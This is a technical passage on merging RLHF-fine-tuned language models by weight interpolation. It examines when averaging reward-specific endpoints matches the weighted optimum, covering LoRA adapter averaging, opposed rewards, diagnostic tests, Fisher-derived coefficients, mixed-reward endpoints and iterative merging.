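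Real runs do not move straight towards the optimum, so a general error bound would be useful. Theorem 4 of Shi and colleagues gives one, the bound 2ℓe^C from the KL section, but its conditions are strict. The error in log-probability must be at most ℓ for every possible response, including those the model would almost never produce. C must bound the KL divergence from the reference policy to each true optimum as well as to each trained endpoint.

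Shi and colleagues argue that C is small in practice, because the penalty and early stopping keep policies near the reference. But early stopping cannot make C small, because it does not change the run's optimum. C also applies to whole responses, so it adds up over their tokens. At C = 10, the factor e^C is about 22,000.

The factor e^C is large even in the three-answer example, where C is 3.03 and e^C is about 21. Suppose that both runs stop 90% of the way along the straight path. The largest error in log-probability is then 0.97, on the answer that the endpoint almost never gives. Theorem 4 bounds the loss as a KL divergence. The bound is 4.0 in reward units (after multiplying by β = 0.1), although every reward lies between 0 and 1. The version without e^C gives 0.19. The actual loss is 0.0004, out of a possible gain of 0.1.

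So the theorem shows that small training errors cannot cause unlimited damage, but it says little about the size of the damage.

### Small weight changes

Limited evidence suggests that a language model's log-probabilities are only roughly linear in its weights. *Watch Where You Linearize* (2026) compares how well linear approximations built around different weights predict the effects of merging. The log-linear theorem uses an approximation around the pre-trained weights, which keeps some predictive signal for language models fine-tuned with LoRA. It predicts less well than one built around other weights, though the gap is narrower than for CLIP image models. These are pilot results from one fine-tuned model, tested on next-token prediction for given texts. The predictions ranked changes in loss on those texts but could not identify which freely generated responses would get worse, and RLHF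 rewards freely generated responses.

*Data-Free Layer-Adaptive Merging via Fisher Information for Long-to-Short Reasoning LLMs* (2026) measured the departure from linearity more directly, using Qwen2.5 and its mathematical version Qwen2.5-Math. It applied half of the weight change to one layer at a time and compared the output with the average of the outputs with no change and with the full change. The distance between the two, as a share of the full change in output, averaged 0.240 for the 1.5-billion-weight model and 0.171 for the 7-billion-weight model, and was largest in the early layers.

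A perfectly linear model would have an error of zero. Half of the weight change should produce half of the change in output, so an error of 0.240 is nearly half of the expected effect. This measurement is relevant to interpolation at λ = 0.5, which also uses half of each task vector. But the test used only eight sequences of random tokens, and turning a general model into a mathematical one may move the weights further than RLHF on a single reward does. In the same experiments, parts of the smaller model behaved linearly only up to about 0.75 times the full change.

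Longer training makes the approximation worse. For small changes, the linear effect is proportional to the weight change and the leading error grows with its square, so doubling the distance doubles the relative error. With a penalty, the weights eventually stop moving when they reach an optimum, but without one they can keep moving indefinitely. Gan and Zhu added a safeguard to their method in case the trained policy's logits grow so large that they overwhelm the reference's. The language-model runs that Rame and colleagues doubled in length had a penalty, so they are weak evidence about long runs without one.

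### Averaging LoRA adapters

Rame and colleagues fine-tuned their language models with LoRA, which freezes a layer's weight matrix W_0 and adds an update BA to it. The update is the product of two thin matrices, usually times a fixed scale. Averaging the updates is a different operation from averaging the factors A and B separately.

The smallest example has one number in each factor. If one adapter has (B, A) = (1, 1) and the other has (−1, −1), both updates equal 1 and the two models are identical. The average of the updates is 1. The average of the factors is (0, 0), whose product is 0, so it erases the fine-tuning. In general, for two adapters and coefficients 1 − λ and λ,

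average of products − product of averages = λ(1 − λ)(B_2 − B_1)(A_2 − A_1)

This identity is exact, and it shows when the distinction matters. If both runs continue from the same adapter and change it only slightly, the right-hand side is a product of two small differences and can be ignored. If both runs keep the same A, it is zero. LoRA normally starts with B at zero and A random, so two runs with different random draws have very different A matrices from the start. Such runs share a reference model but not the initial values of the factors being averaged.

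*Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) explains that averaging adapters' factors multiplies each adapter's own update by the square of its coefficient and adds cross terms, such as B_1A_2, that belong to neither adapter. At λ = 0.5, this scales each update to a quarter of its strength, whereas averaging the updates themselves would scale it to half. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) identifies the same risk of cancellation for independently trained adapters, and rotates their factors into a common orientation before averaging them.

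Some published methods combine the LoRA updates, and others average the factors. *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape* (2026) calls linear combination of the updates the most common way to merge LoRA adapters, and the paper on LLM judges also merges updates. But *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), which infers interpolation coefficients from a user's choices between pairs of responses, averages the factors unless it states otherwise. Its setting is close to that of rewarded soups, so a developer cannot assume that a method described as interpolating LoRA models averages their weights.

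The performance lost by merging A and B separately varies across experiments. *Decouple and Orthogonalize* (2025) reports an average drop of over 10% and attributes it to the cross terms. *Mostly Reading* (2026), which merges adapters trained on documents, measures the effect of the cross terms separately from the loss of scale. For N adapters, averaging each factor gives every update a strength of 1/N², compared with 1/N when averaging the updates. Scaling each factor by 1/√N instead restores the strength to 1/N and keeps the cross terms. On open-book questions, that version scored between 0.008 below and 0.035 above merging the updates, while averaging with the wrong scale lowered the retained score by 0.176 to 0.348. On eight image tasks, however, the cross terms lowered scores by about ten points even at matched strength. None of these experiments merged adapters trained on conflicting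 rewards.

### Rewards that are not too opposed

The log-linear theorem holds for opposed rewards, even if one is exactly the negative of the other. But opposed rewards make violations of the other assumptions more harmful, because they increase both the distance between the endpoints and the ratio of their curvatures.

The distance follows from the formula for the endpoints. In a log-linear model, the difference between them is d = (a_2 − a_1)/β. If both rewards have variance v over the reference model's responses and correlation ρ with each other, then

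dᵀF_0 d = 2v(1 − ρ)/β²

Moving from a correlation of 0.9 to one of −0.9 multiplies this squared distance by 19. The midpoint error from nonlinear log-probabilities grows roughly in proportion to the squared distance, so it also increases about 19-fold. The KL divergence it causes grows with the square of the error, so the loss could rise by a factor of about 360 if the errors stay small enough for the approximation to hold.

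At the reference model, the penalised score i has curvature βF_0 − G_i, where G_i is the matrix of second derivatives of reward i. Because G_i is linear in the reward, a second reward that is the negative of the first has curvature βF_0 + G_1. In a direction where G_1 is half as large as βF_0, the two curvatures are 0.5 and 1.5 times that of the penalty, so M, the largest ratio between them, is at least 3. Two identical rewards would have M = 1. A stronger penalty reduces the squared distance, which falls as 1/β², and moves M towards 1.

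This supports both explanations Rame and colleagues gave for their weaker results on dissimilar rewards. They acknowledge that interpolation would probably do even worse on fully antagonistic rewards. A developer merging helpfulness and harmlessness models has reason to be stricter about the other conditions when the rewards conflict.

| Assumption | What practice often does | Effect on averaging |
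|---|---|---|
| Equal β | Tunes β, or a limit on KL divergence, separately for each reward | λ = w is wrong; λ_i proportional to w_i β_i is right |
| Fixed reward scale | Divides rewards by their spread within a group | Effective β varies with the reward, the prompt and the stage of training |
| Same prompts | Trains each objective on its own prompts | The optimum can leave the line, and a stronger penalty does not bring it back |
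| A penalty on KL(π_θ‖π_0) | Adds an estimate to the loss whose gradient belongs to another penalty, or averages to about zero | The geometric mixture is no longer the optimum |
| Some KL penalty | Sometimes drops it | The result depends on the path of training; equal natural gradient runs still match |
| Endpoints at their optimum | Stops after a fixed number of steps | Acts like a larger β for slower objectives; Theorem 4 is too loose to measure the loss |
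| Log-probabilities linear in the weights | Departs noticeably from linearity, more so after large weight changes | Averaged weights only approximate the geometric mixture |
| Averaging the weights themselves | Sometimes averages LoRA factors | Shrinks the updates and adds cross terms, unless the adapters stay close |
| Rewards not strongly opposed | Trains on helpfulness and harmlessness | Harmless if everything else holds; otherwise multiplies the other losses |

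## How can the conditions be tested and restored?

A developer who already has the endpoint models can test most of the conditions without further training. The test that takes the least compute needs only the endpoints' scores, and the one that takes the most needs one extra training run.

### Scores at the endpoints

For quadratic scores, the best coefficient for preference w depends only on Δ_1 and Δ_2, the drop in each score from its own endpoint model to the other one:

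λ = w Δ_2 / ((1 − w) Δ_1 + w Δ_2)

If this differs much from w, the common advice to set λ = w is wrong for these endpoints.

If training used a KL penalty, the scores must include it. A strong penalty keeps every model close to the reference, where the raw rewards change almost linearly with the weights. The raw rewards therefore have no peak at the endpoints, and the formula does not apply to them. For example, in a log-linear model with two uncorrelated rewards, where the second has three times the standard deviation of the first, the penalised drops are equal and correctly give λ = 0.5 at equal preferences. The raw drops are in the ratio 1 to 9 and give λ = 0.9, which loses 64% of the optimum's gain over the reference model. Including the penalty requires only the log-probability of each response under the endpoint and under the reference.

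### One score at the midpoint

The same theory predicts the scores of every averaged model. At coefficient λ, the first score should lose λ²Δ_1 and the second (1 − λ)²Δ_2, so at the midpoint each should lose a quarter of its full drop. Checking the midpoint takes one more model evaluation.

The Llama-2 models that Shi and colleagues trained for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour show why the check is worth making. Write Δ_ij for the drop in reward i from its own endpoint to endpoint j. If the curvatures are proportional, Δ_12/Δ_21 equals η_1/η_2, the ratio of the two curvatures, so multiplying the ratios around all three pairs must give 1:

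(Δ_12/Δ_21) (Δ_23/Δ_32) (Δ_31/Δ_13) = 1

The reported scores give 1.16, and the three ratios lie between 0.99 and 1.14. From the endpoints alone, λ = w looks about right.

The nine scores also predict the score of the equal average. That average differs from θ_1 by a third of (θ_2 − θ_1) + (θ_3 − θ_1). The squared length of a sum of two vectors is twice the sum of their squared lengths, minus the squared length of their difference. The first reward should therefore drop by

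[2Δ_12 + 2Δ_13 − (η_1/η_2) Δ_23] / 9

This expression and the matching ones for the other rewards predict 0.98 for helpfulness, 0.97 for harmlessness and 1.26 for humour. The averaged model actually scored 0.49, 0.22 and 0.46, much closer to the mean of the endpoints, as we would expect if the raw rewards are nearly linear in the weights. The published scores leave out the KL penalty, so we cannot use them to check whether the penalised scores follow a parabola.

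The midpoint test can pass even when interpolation is not optimal. In the two-weight example from *Bone Soups*, the midpoint scores −2 and −5, exactly a quarter of the drops of 8 and 20 between the endpoints, so the test passes. Yet no average strictly between the endpoints is Pareto-optimal, because better models lie off the line. The test misses them because it only evaluates models on the line.

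It can also fail when interpolation is exact. In the two-answer example from the KL section, the first reward is always 0 and the second is 2 for the first answer only. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 leaves the model log-linear, so λ = w is still exact.

| Score | Drop to the other endpoint | Drop at the midpoint | Share of the full drop | Share predicted by a parabola |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J_1 | 0.302 | 0.164 | 54% | 25% |
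| J_2 | 0.663 | 0.065 | 10% | 25% |

At equal preferences, the quadratic formula gives λ = 0.69 instead of 0.5, which loses about 5% of the available gain over the reference model. So a failed midpoint test rules out the formula but not interpolation. The developer can then score several values of λ directly or test the condition that the KL theorem needs.

### Do the log-probabilities add up?

Liu and colleagues test that condition, linearity, with the regression described in the KL section. The regression predicts a merged model's log-probability changes from those of the specialists, and the share of variance it leaves unexplained is the linearity error. They accept a model if the error is at most 0.10. The test needs no labelled answers or reward models.

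By this measure, the merge with coefficients of 0.75 passed (R² of 0.935) and the one with coefficients of 1.5 failed. In the failed merge, the domain's specialist accounted for less than a quarter of the merged model's change.

R² is only a proportion, so it doesn't tell a developer how much reward nonlinearity costs. A small modification solves this problem and that of the regression's free slope. Sample responses y from the averaged model and compute

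e(y) = log π_θ(λ)(y|x) − Σ λ_i log π_θi(y|x)

If averaging the weights produced exactly the geometric mixture, e would be the same for every response to a prompt. Otherwise, the mixture's normaliser is the average of exp(−e) over the samples, so the divergence from the averaged model to the mixture is

KL = E[e] + log E[exp(−e)] ≈ ½ Var(e)

The approximation holds when e varies little. By the identity from the KL section, the averaged model scores lower than the mixture by β times this divergence on the weighted objective with λ = w. If β is 0.1 and e has a standard deviation of 0.5 within a prompt, the gap is about 0.0125. The calculation should use whole responses, because small errors on each token can add up or cancel over a long answer.

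Passing this test shows that weight averaging reproduces the geometric mixture, but not that the mixture is good. In the three-answer model, the log-probabilities are exactly linear, yet averaging endpoints trained by plain gradient ascent gave a lower average reward than the reference model.

The plain average of Liu and colleagues' specialists should also pass the test, since it moves the weights less than the merge at 0.75 did. But it scored nearly four points below the merge with coefficients of 0.63.

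### One model trained at an interior preference

None of these tests checks whether a better model exists away from the endpoints. To find out, a developer has to train a model there, for example on the weighted objective at w = 0.5. This third run adds 50% to the training already done for the two endpoints.

For exactly quadratic scores and two objectives, either every average is Pareto-optimal or none strictly between the endpoints is, so a single interior optimum on the line settles the question for all preferences. Real scores are not exactly quadratic, but this result is still a good reason to test the middle of the range before training a full grid.

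The new run should use the same reference model, prompts, β and number of steps as the endpoint runs, and models should be compared on penalised scores. Comparing the new model with the average at λ = w tests matching, and comparing it with the best average tests reachability. If the new model scores higher than the average by more than the difference between two random seeds, the average is not optimal. An equal or lower score proves much less, as with any retrained model.

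The extra model is useful even if interpolation fails the test. Rame and colleagues suggested averaging it with each endpoint, which replaces one long line with two shorter ones that meet near the true front.

### Coefficients from Fisher information

Some conditions take almost no extra work to restore before training. A developer can use the same prompts and β for every run and average the LoRA updates instead of their factors. For objectives that apply to separate prompts, the disentanglement penalties described earlier reduce interference. If the endpoints were already trained on different prompts, the easiest repair is to compute better coefficients.

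Liu and colleagues derive such coefficients from *multi-teacher distillation*, which trains one model to match several specialists. The model generates responses to each domain's prompts, and training reduces its KL divergence from that domain's specialist. Their Theorem 1 is the second-order expansion from the KL section, which the Fisher merge minimizes. It assumes the divergences are smooth over a region containing all the specialists, and its error grows with the cube of the distance.

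A language model's full Fisher matrix is too large to compute, so they consider only models of the form θ_0 + Σ α_i τ_i. Let p_d be the importance of domain d, and let S_d be the small matrix with entries τ_iᵀF_dτ_j. It has one row and one column per specialist. The best coefficients solve

(Σ p_d S_d) α = Σ p_d S_d e_d

where e_d is 1 for specialist d and 0 for the others. The coefficients do not have to sum to 1, which makes the formula cover three cases from earlier sections:

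- If both runs use the same prompts and the endpoints are close, S_1 = S_2 and α = p, which is plain averaging.
- If each task vector changes only its own domain's outputs, S_1 has a single nonzero entry in the first position and S_2 has one in the second. The solution is α = (1, 1), which adds the task vectors in full.
- In the example where each run damaged the other's prompts, S_1 has diagonal entries 1 and 4 and S_2 has 4 and 1. The solution is (0.2, 0.2), the optimum that no average could reach.

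Computing S_d does not require gradients. Close to the reference, task vector τ_i changes a response's log-probability by about specialist i's implicit reward, up to a constant, so S_d is approximately the covariance of the specialists' implicit rewards on domain d. Liu and colleagues instead use the average of the products of these rewards, which gives an upper bound. They estimated it by running the models on unlabelled prompts, which took less than 2 GPU-hours.

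The importance p_d of each domain is usually unknown, so the preferred version minimises the largest domain error instead of the weighted sum. The merges were tested on SmolLM3-3B, an open model with 3 billion weights.

| Method | Coefficients for mathematics, coding and instructions | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 28.24% |
| Distillation for 600 steps | none | 30.93% |
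| Smallest average error, one shared coefficient | 0.626, 0.626, 0.626 | 31.96% |
| Smallest average error, separate coefficients | 0.527, 0.609, 0.821 | 31.90% |
| Smallest worst-case error, separate coefficients | 0.597, 0.620, 0.800 | 32.52% |
| Worst-case merge plus further mathematics training | as above | 33.03% |
| Each prompt sent to its own specialist | none | 35.68% |

The merge beat a distillation run that took 144 GPU-hours. Most of the improvement over plain averaging came from scaling up all three coefficients. A single shared coefficient did as well as three separate ones when the program minimised the average error. Minimising the worst-case error added only 0.6 points.

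The full method then trains a copy of the merged model on mathematics, the domain with the largest remaining error relative to the size of its implicit reward. Adding the whole update to the merge raised the linearity error to 0.72, so Liu and colleagues added one-eighth of it, which kept the error at 0.07. Accuracy rose by 0.51 points overall but by only 0.07 points in mathematics. The rest of the gain came from coding and instruction following, which received no extra training. The overall gain is small and needs replication.

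Training the merge further on all three domains at once made it worse. After 20 to 50 steps, mean accuracy was between 30.5% and 32.3%, even with a KL penalty for diverging from the merge. A lack of improvement after brief extra training therefore doesn't prove that an average is optimal.

On a second model, Qwen3-4B, the merge of mathematics and coding specialists scored 53.34%, and adding half of the update from further training in each domain raised this to 54.14%. The best distillation method scored 53.79%.

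The specialists covered separate domains and their rewards did not conflict, so these results provide little evidence about helpfulness and harmlessness. The formula is also less useful when the objectives share prompts. Its result is then close to plain averaging if the endpoints are close together, and much worse if they are as far apart as in the three-answer model. The linearity test would not detect this, so the developer has to compare the penalised scores of the merge and the plain average.

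The worst-case version also drops the preferences and returns a single compromise. Tracing a front would require going back to the weighted formula with p = w, and none of these experiments did that.

### Endpoints trained on mixed rewards

Another repair is to train better endpoints. In *Bone Soups*, Xie and colleagues train each endpoint on a mixture that favours one reward. With two rewards and a share b between 0.5 and 1, the first endpoint maximises b r_1 + (1 − b) r_2 and the second maximises (1 − b) r_1 + b r_2. The interpolation coefficient that corresponds to preference w is then

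λ = (w − (1 − b)) / (2b − 1)

This gives λ = 0 at w = 1 − b and λ = 1 at w = b, where the endpoints are optimal. Preferences outside that range require a negative coefficient, so the developer has to extrapolate past an endpoint. For example, with b = 0.6, a preference of 0.1 requires λ = −1.5.

The two-weight example shows both effects. With b = 0.6, the endpoints move to (1.8, −0.45) and (2.2, −0.71), and their midpoint is about (2, −0.58), close to the optimum at (2, −0.6). The table also shows the loss in the weighted objective at other preferences. The last column gives the loss at the best point on the two line segments joining the single-reward endpoints to a model trained at w = 0.5.

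| Preference w | Single-reward endpoints, λ = w | Single-reward endpoints, best λ | Mixed-reward endpoints, b = 0.6 | Single-reward endpoints plus a model at w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.874 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.224 | 0.098 | 0.263 | 0.026 |
| 0.25 | 0.723 | 0.263 | 0.024 | 0.038 |
| 0.5 | 0.900 | 0.257 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.389 | 0.092 | 0.013 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.219 | 0 |

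Endpoints trained on mixed rewards are nearly perfect in the middle of the front but worse than ordinary endpoints at its edges. A larger b moves the endpoints apart, which improves results at the edges and worsens them in the middle. Training a third model keeps losses small everywhere but requires one more run.

*Merge and Guide* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up paper, proves that mixed-reward endpoints beat single-reward endpoints for preferences between 0.14 and 0.86 when b = 0.6. For any b, the range covers at least the middle 71%. The theorem assumes that each reward falls equally fast in every direction, that the two rewards fall at different rates, and that the single-reward method uses λ = w. Under the same assumptions about the rewards, Lemma 2 of Rame and colleagues shows that single-reward endpoints lose nothing if the developer corrects λ for the two rates. The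 theorem therefore shows an advantage over single-reward endpoints merged with a poorly chosen λ, which a developer could correct using four scores.

In a log-linear model whose features capture the rewards, the two methods produce exactly the same model, because λ restores the intended share of each reward. Mixing can still help real networks because it brings the endpoints closer together. In the log-linear model, it multiplies the distance between them by 2b − 1. When b = 0.6, errors that grow with the square of the distance would shrink to 4% of their original size, at least between the endpoints.

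Mixed rewards may also make training more reliable. In *Merge and Guide*, training on a single reward made the KL divergence from the starting model rise faster, which triggered early stopping. A model trained mainly for factual accuracy, with some importance given to other rewards, was more factually accurate than one trained for factual accuracy alone. This benefit came from better endpoints, not from curvature.

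The language-model results favour the method. Xie and colleagues measured hypervolume as the area a front dominates, so larger is better, unlike in the experiments of Rame and colleagues. The first three rows use Llama-2-7B and the rest use T5-large.

| Pair of objectives | Rewarded soups | Mixed-reward endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | 1.06 | 1.24 |
| Helpfulness and humour | 1.12 | 1.24 |
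| Faithfulness and quality of summaries | 0.61 | 1.12 |
| Factual accuracy and relevance | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Completeness and relevance | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Factual accuracy and completeness | 0.17 | 0.20 |

Logit averaging did no better than rewarded soups on the first three pairs, scoring 1.08, 1.09 and 0.62. On the summaries, a method that writes the desired reward scores into the prompt reached 1.23, higher than mixed-reward endpoints, but its front had only six points.

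They also measured *controllability*, the share of preference pairs for which the models' rewards are in the same order as the preferences. For helpfulness and harmlessness, it was 0.84 with rewarded soups and 1.00 with mixed-reward endpoints. Controllability is an easy check that changing λ changes the model in the right direction. A perfect score does not imply matching, because the rewards can be in the right order while the models are still far from the optimum.

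After merging, Xie and colleagues also push the model further from the reference model, by 10% to 50% of the weight change, and choose the amount on held-out data. In a log-linear model, a 50% push is equivalent to reducing β by a third. They compute hypervolumes from raw rewards without a KL penalty, so part of the gain may come from this extra distance from the reference model. In one test, they replaced the corrected coefficients with λ = w, and the merged models fell below rewarded soups on factual accuracy and completeness, so training on mixed rewards is not enough on its own.

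GPT-4 also preferred the new models on factual accuracy and relevance, but no humans evaluated them. Like rewarded soups, the method trains one endpoint per reward. It also uses short runs, at 20% of the full length, to choose b from three values. If the developer discards those runs, training takes 60% more compute.

*Merge and Guide* adds a second network that estimates the eventual reward of each possible next token and uses the estimates to adjust the merged model's probabilities. Using a separate estimator for each objective raised hypervolume by 4.4% over mixed-reward endpoints for helpfulness and harmlessness, and by 15.8% for helpfulness and humour. Averaging the estimators' weights, instead of running one per objective, reduced hypervolume by only 1.9% on the first pair. The method still runs at least two networks for every token, whereas weight interpolation alone runs one.

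### Merging during training

The last repair merges the models repeatedly instead of once. In *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards*, Ghari, Sciabola and Wang (2025) train one model per objective, average their weights every m steps, and resume training all the models from the average.

If m = 1, every model takes a single gradient step from the same weights ρ. Averaging the results with coefficients w gives

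Σ w_i (ρ + η ∇J_i(ρ)) = ρ + η ∇J_w(ρ)

where η is the learning rate. This is one step of training on the weighted objective. If m equals the total number of steps T, the models merge only at the end, which is rewarded soups. The equivalence at m = 1 holds for plain gradient steps. The experiments used Adam, an optimiser that rescales each run's gradient separately, so it would hold only approximately there.

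For quadratic scores, we can work out where intermediate values of m lead. After m steps from ρ, model i is at θ_i + (I − ηH_i)^m (ρ − θ_i). If training continues until merging no longer changes ρ, then

Σ w_i [I − (I − ηH_i)^m] (ρ − θ_i) = 0

This is the general formula for the optimum with the curvature H_i replaced by I − (I − ηH_i)^m. When m = 1, the replacement is ηH_i and η cancels, so ρ is the exact optimum. As m grows, the replacement approaches the identity matrix for every reward, so ρ approaches the plain average with λ = w.

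In the two-weight example with equal preferences and η = 0.05, the loss depends on m as follows.

| Steps between merges | Loss in the weighted objective |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.069 |
| 8 | 0.278 |
| 16 | 0.620 |
| Very many | 0.900 |

Merging every eight steps is slightly worse than merging once with the best λ, which loses 0.257. The result depends on how far each model moves between merges, so a smaller learning rate allows a larger m.

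Ghari and colleagues prove a bound on the loss after T steps. They assume that each objective's loss (the score with its sign reversed) is *strongly convex*, meaning that it curves upwards by at least μ > 0 in every direction. They also assume that its curvature is at most L and that its gradient never exceeds G. If every objective takes part in every step, the bound is

[12L²Δ* + 16L(m − 1)²G²] / (μ²(γ + T)) + γL‖θ_0 − θ*‖² / (2(γ + T))

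Here Δ* is how much worse the objectives are, on average, at the shared optimum θ* than at their own optima, and γ = max(8L/μ, m) − 1. The learning rate shrinks over time, which removes the error that remained with a constant rate in the table above. For a fixed m, the bound falls in proportion to 1/T.

At m = T the bound does not fall as T grows. The term (m − 1)² becomes (T − 1)² while its denominator grows only in proportion to T, so this part of the bound grows with T. The last term approaches L‖θ_0 − θ*‖²/4 instead of zero. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for rewarded soups, though this doesn't mean that they get worse with longer training. No guarantee should be expected, because the endpoints converge to their own optima and the average of those is generally not θ*.

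The paper suggests that a moderate m may be best, but its bound does not support this when all objectives take part in every step. Increasing m beyond 8L/μ raises γ, which reduces the term with Δ*. But strong convexity limits Δ* to G²/(2μ), so the term with (m − 1)² always increases by more than the Δ* term decreases. The bound is therefore smallest at m = 1, which is ordinary training on the weighted objective.

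The convexity assumption is also restrictive. Even a log-linear model with a KL penalty can violate it, as in the earlier example where a score fell below the chord, although averaging is exact in that case. The gradient of a strongly convex loss also grows without limit away from its minimum, so it can stay within the limit G only in a bounded region. Ghari and colleagues acknowledge that convexity may not hold in practice and use the theorem as a guide to the effects of the settings.

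The experiments do favour intermediate values of m. They used GPT-2 models trained to generate small molecules and DNA sequences, and a 3-billion-weight Llama model trained to summarise Reddit posts. Each task had three rewards of equal importance.

| Task | m and T | Training on combined rewards | Rewarded soups | Iterative merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules | 4 and 100 | 1.291 | 1.306 | 1.402 |
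| DNA sequences | 8 and 200 | 0.567 | 0.567 | 0.593 |
| Summaries | 40 and 160 | 0.453 | 0.473 | 0.485 |

The scores for molecules and DNA average only the outputs that no other output from the same model dominated. They therefore measure a model's best outputs, not the average reward that the theorems concern. Measuring the best outputs suits drug design, where a few excellent candidates are enough. The score for summaries also includes ROUGE, which measures overlap with a reference summary.

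The advantage of iterative merging depends on the training algorithm. On the DNA task, Ghari and colleagues replaced PPO with RLOO, which does not use a learned estimate of future reward. Iterative merging then scored 0.583, rewarded soups 0.581 and combined training 0.579. The combined-reward baseline also differed from the weighted objective in their formulas, so the table does not show that iterative merging beats exact weighted training. On the molecules, iterative merging had the highest average but the least even performance across the three rewards.

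For the summaries, they tried seven sets of coefficients at every merge and kept the model with the highest average reward, which is closer to tuning λ than to setting λ = w. On the DNA task with RLOO, choosing among ten sets did slightly worse than always using equal coefficients (0.579 vs. 0.583). They suggest that the reward models were not accurate enough to identify the best merge.

Iterative merging also requires more training than the other repairs if a developer wants the whole front. Each merge builds one preference into all the models, so a new preference requires new training. With three objectives, iterative merging takes three runs of T steps for each preference, while retraining on the weighted objective takes one. Rewarded soups need three runs in total, regardless of the number of preferences.
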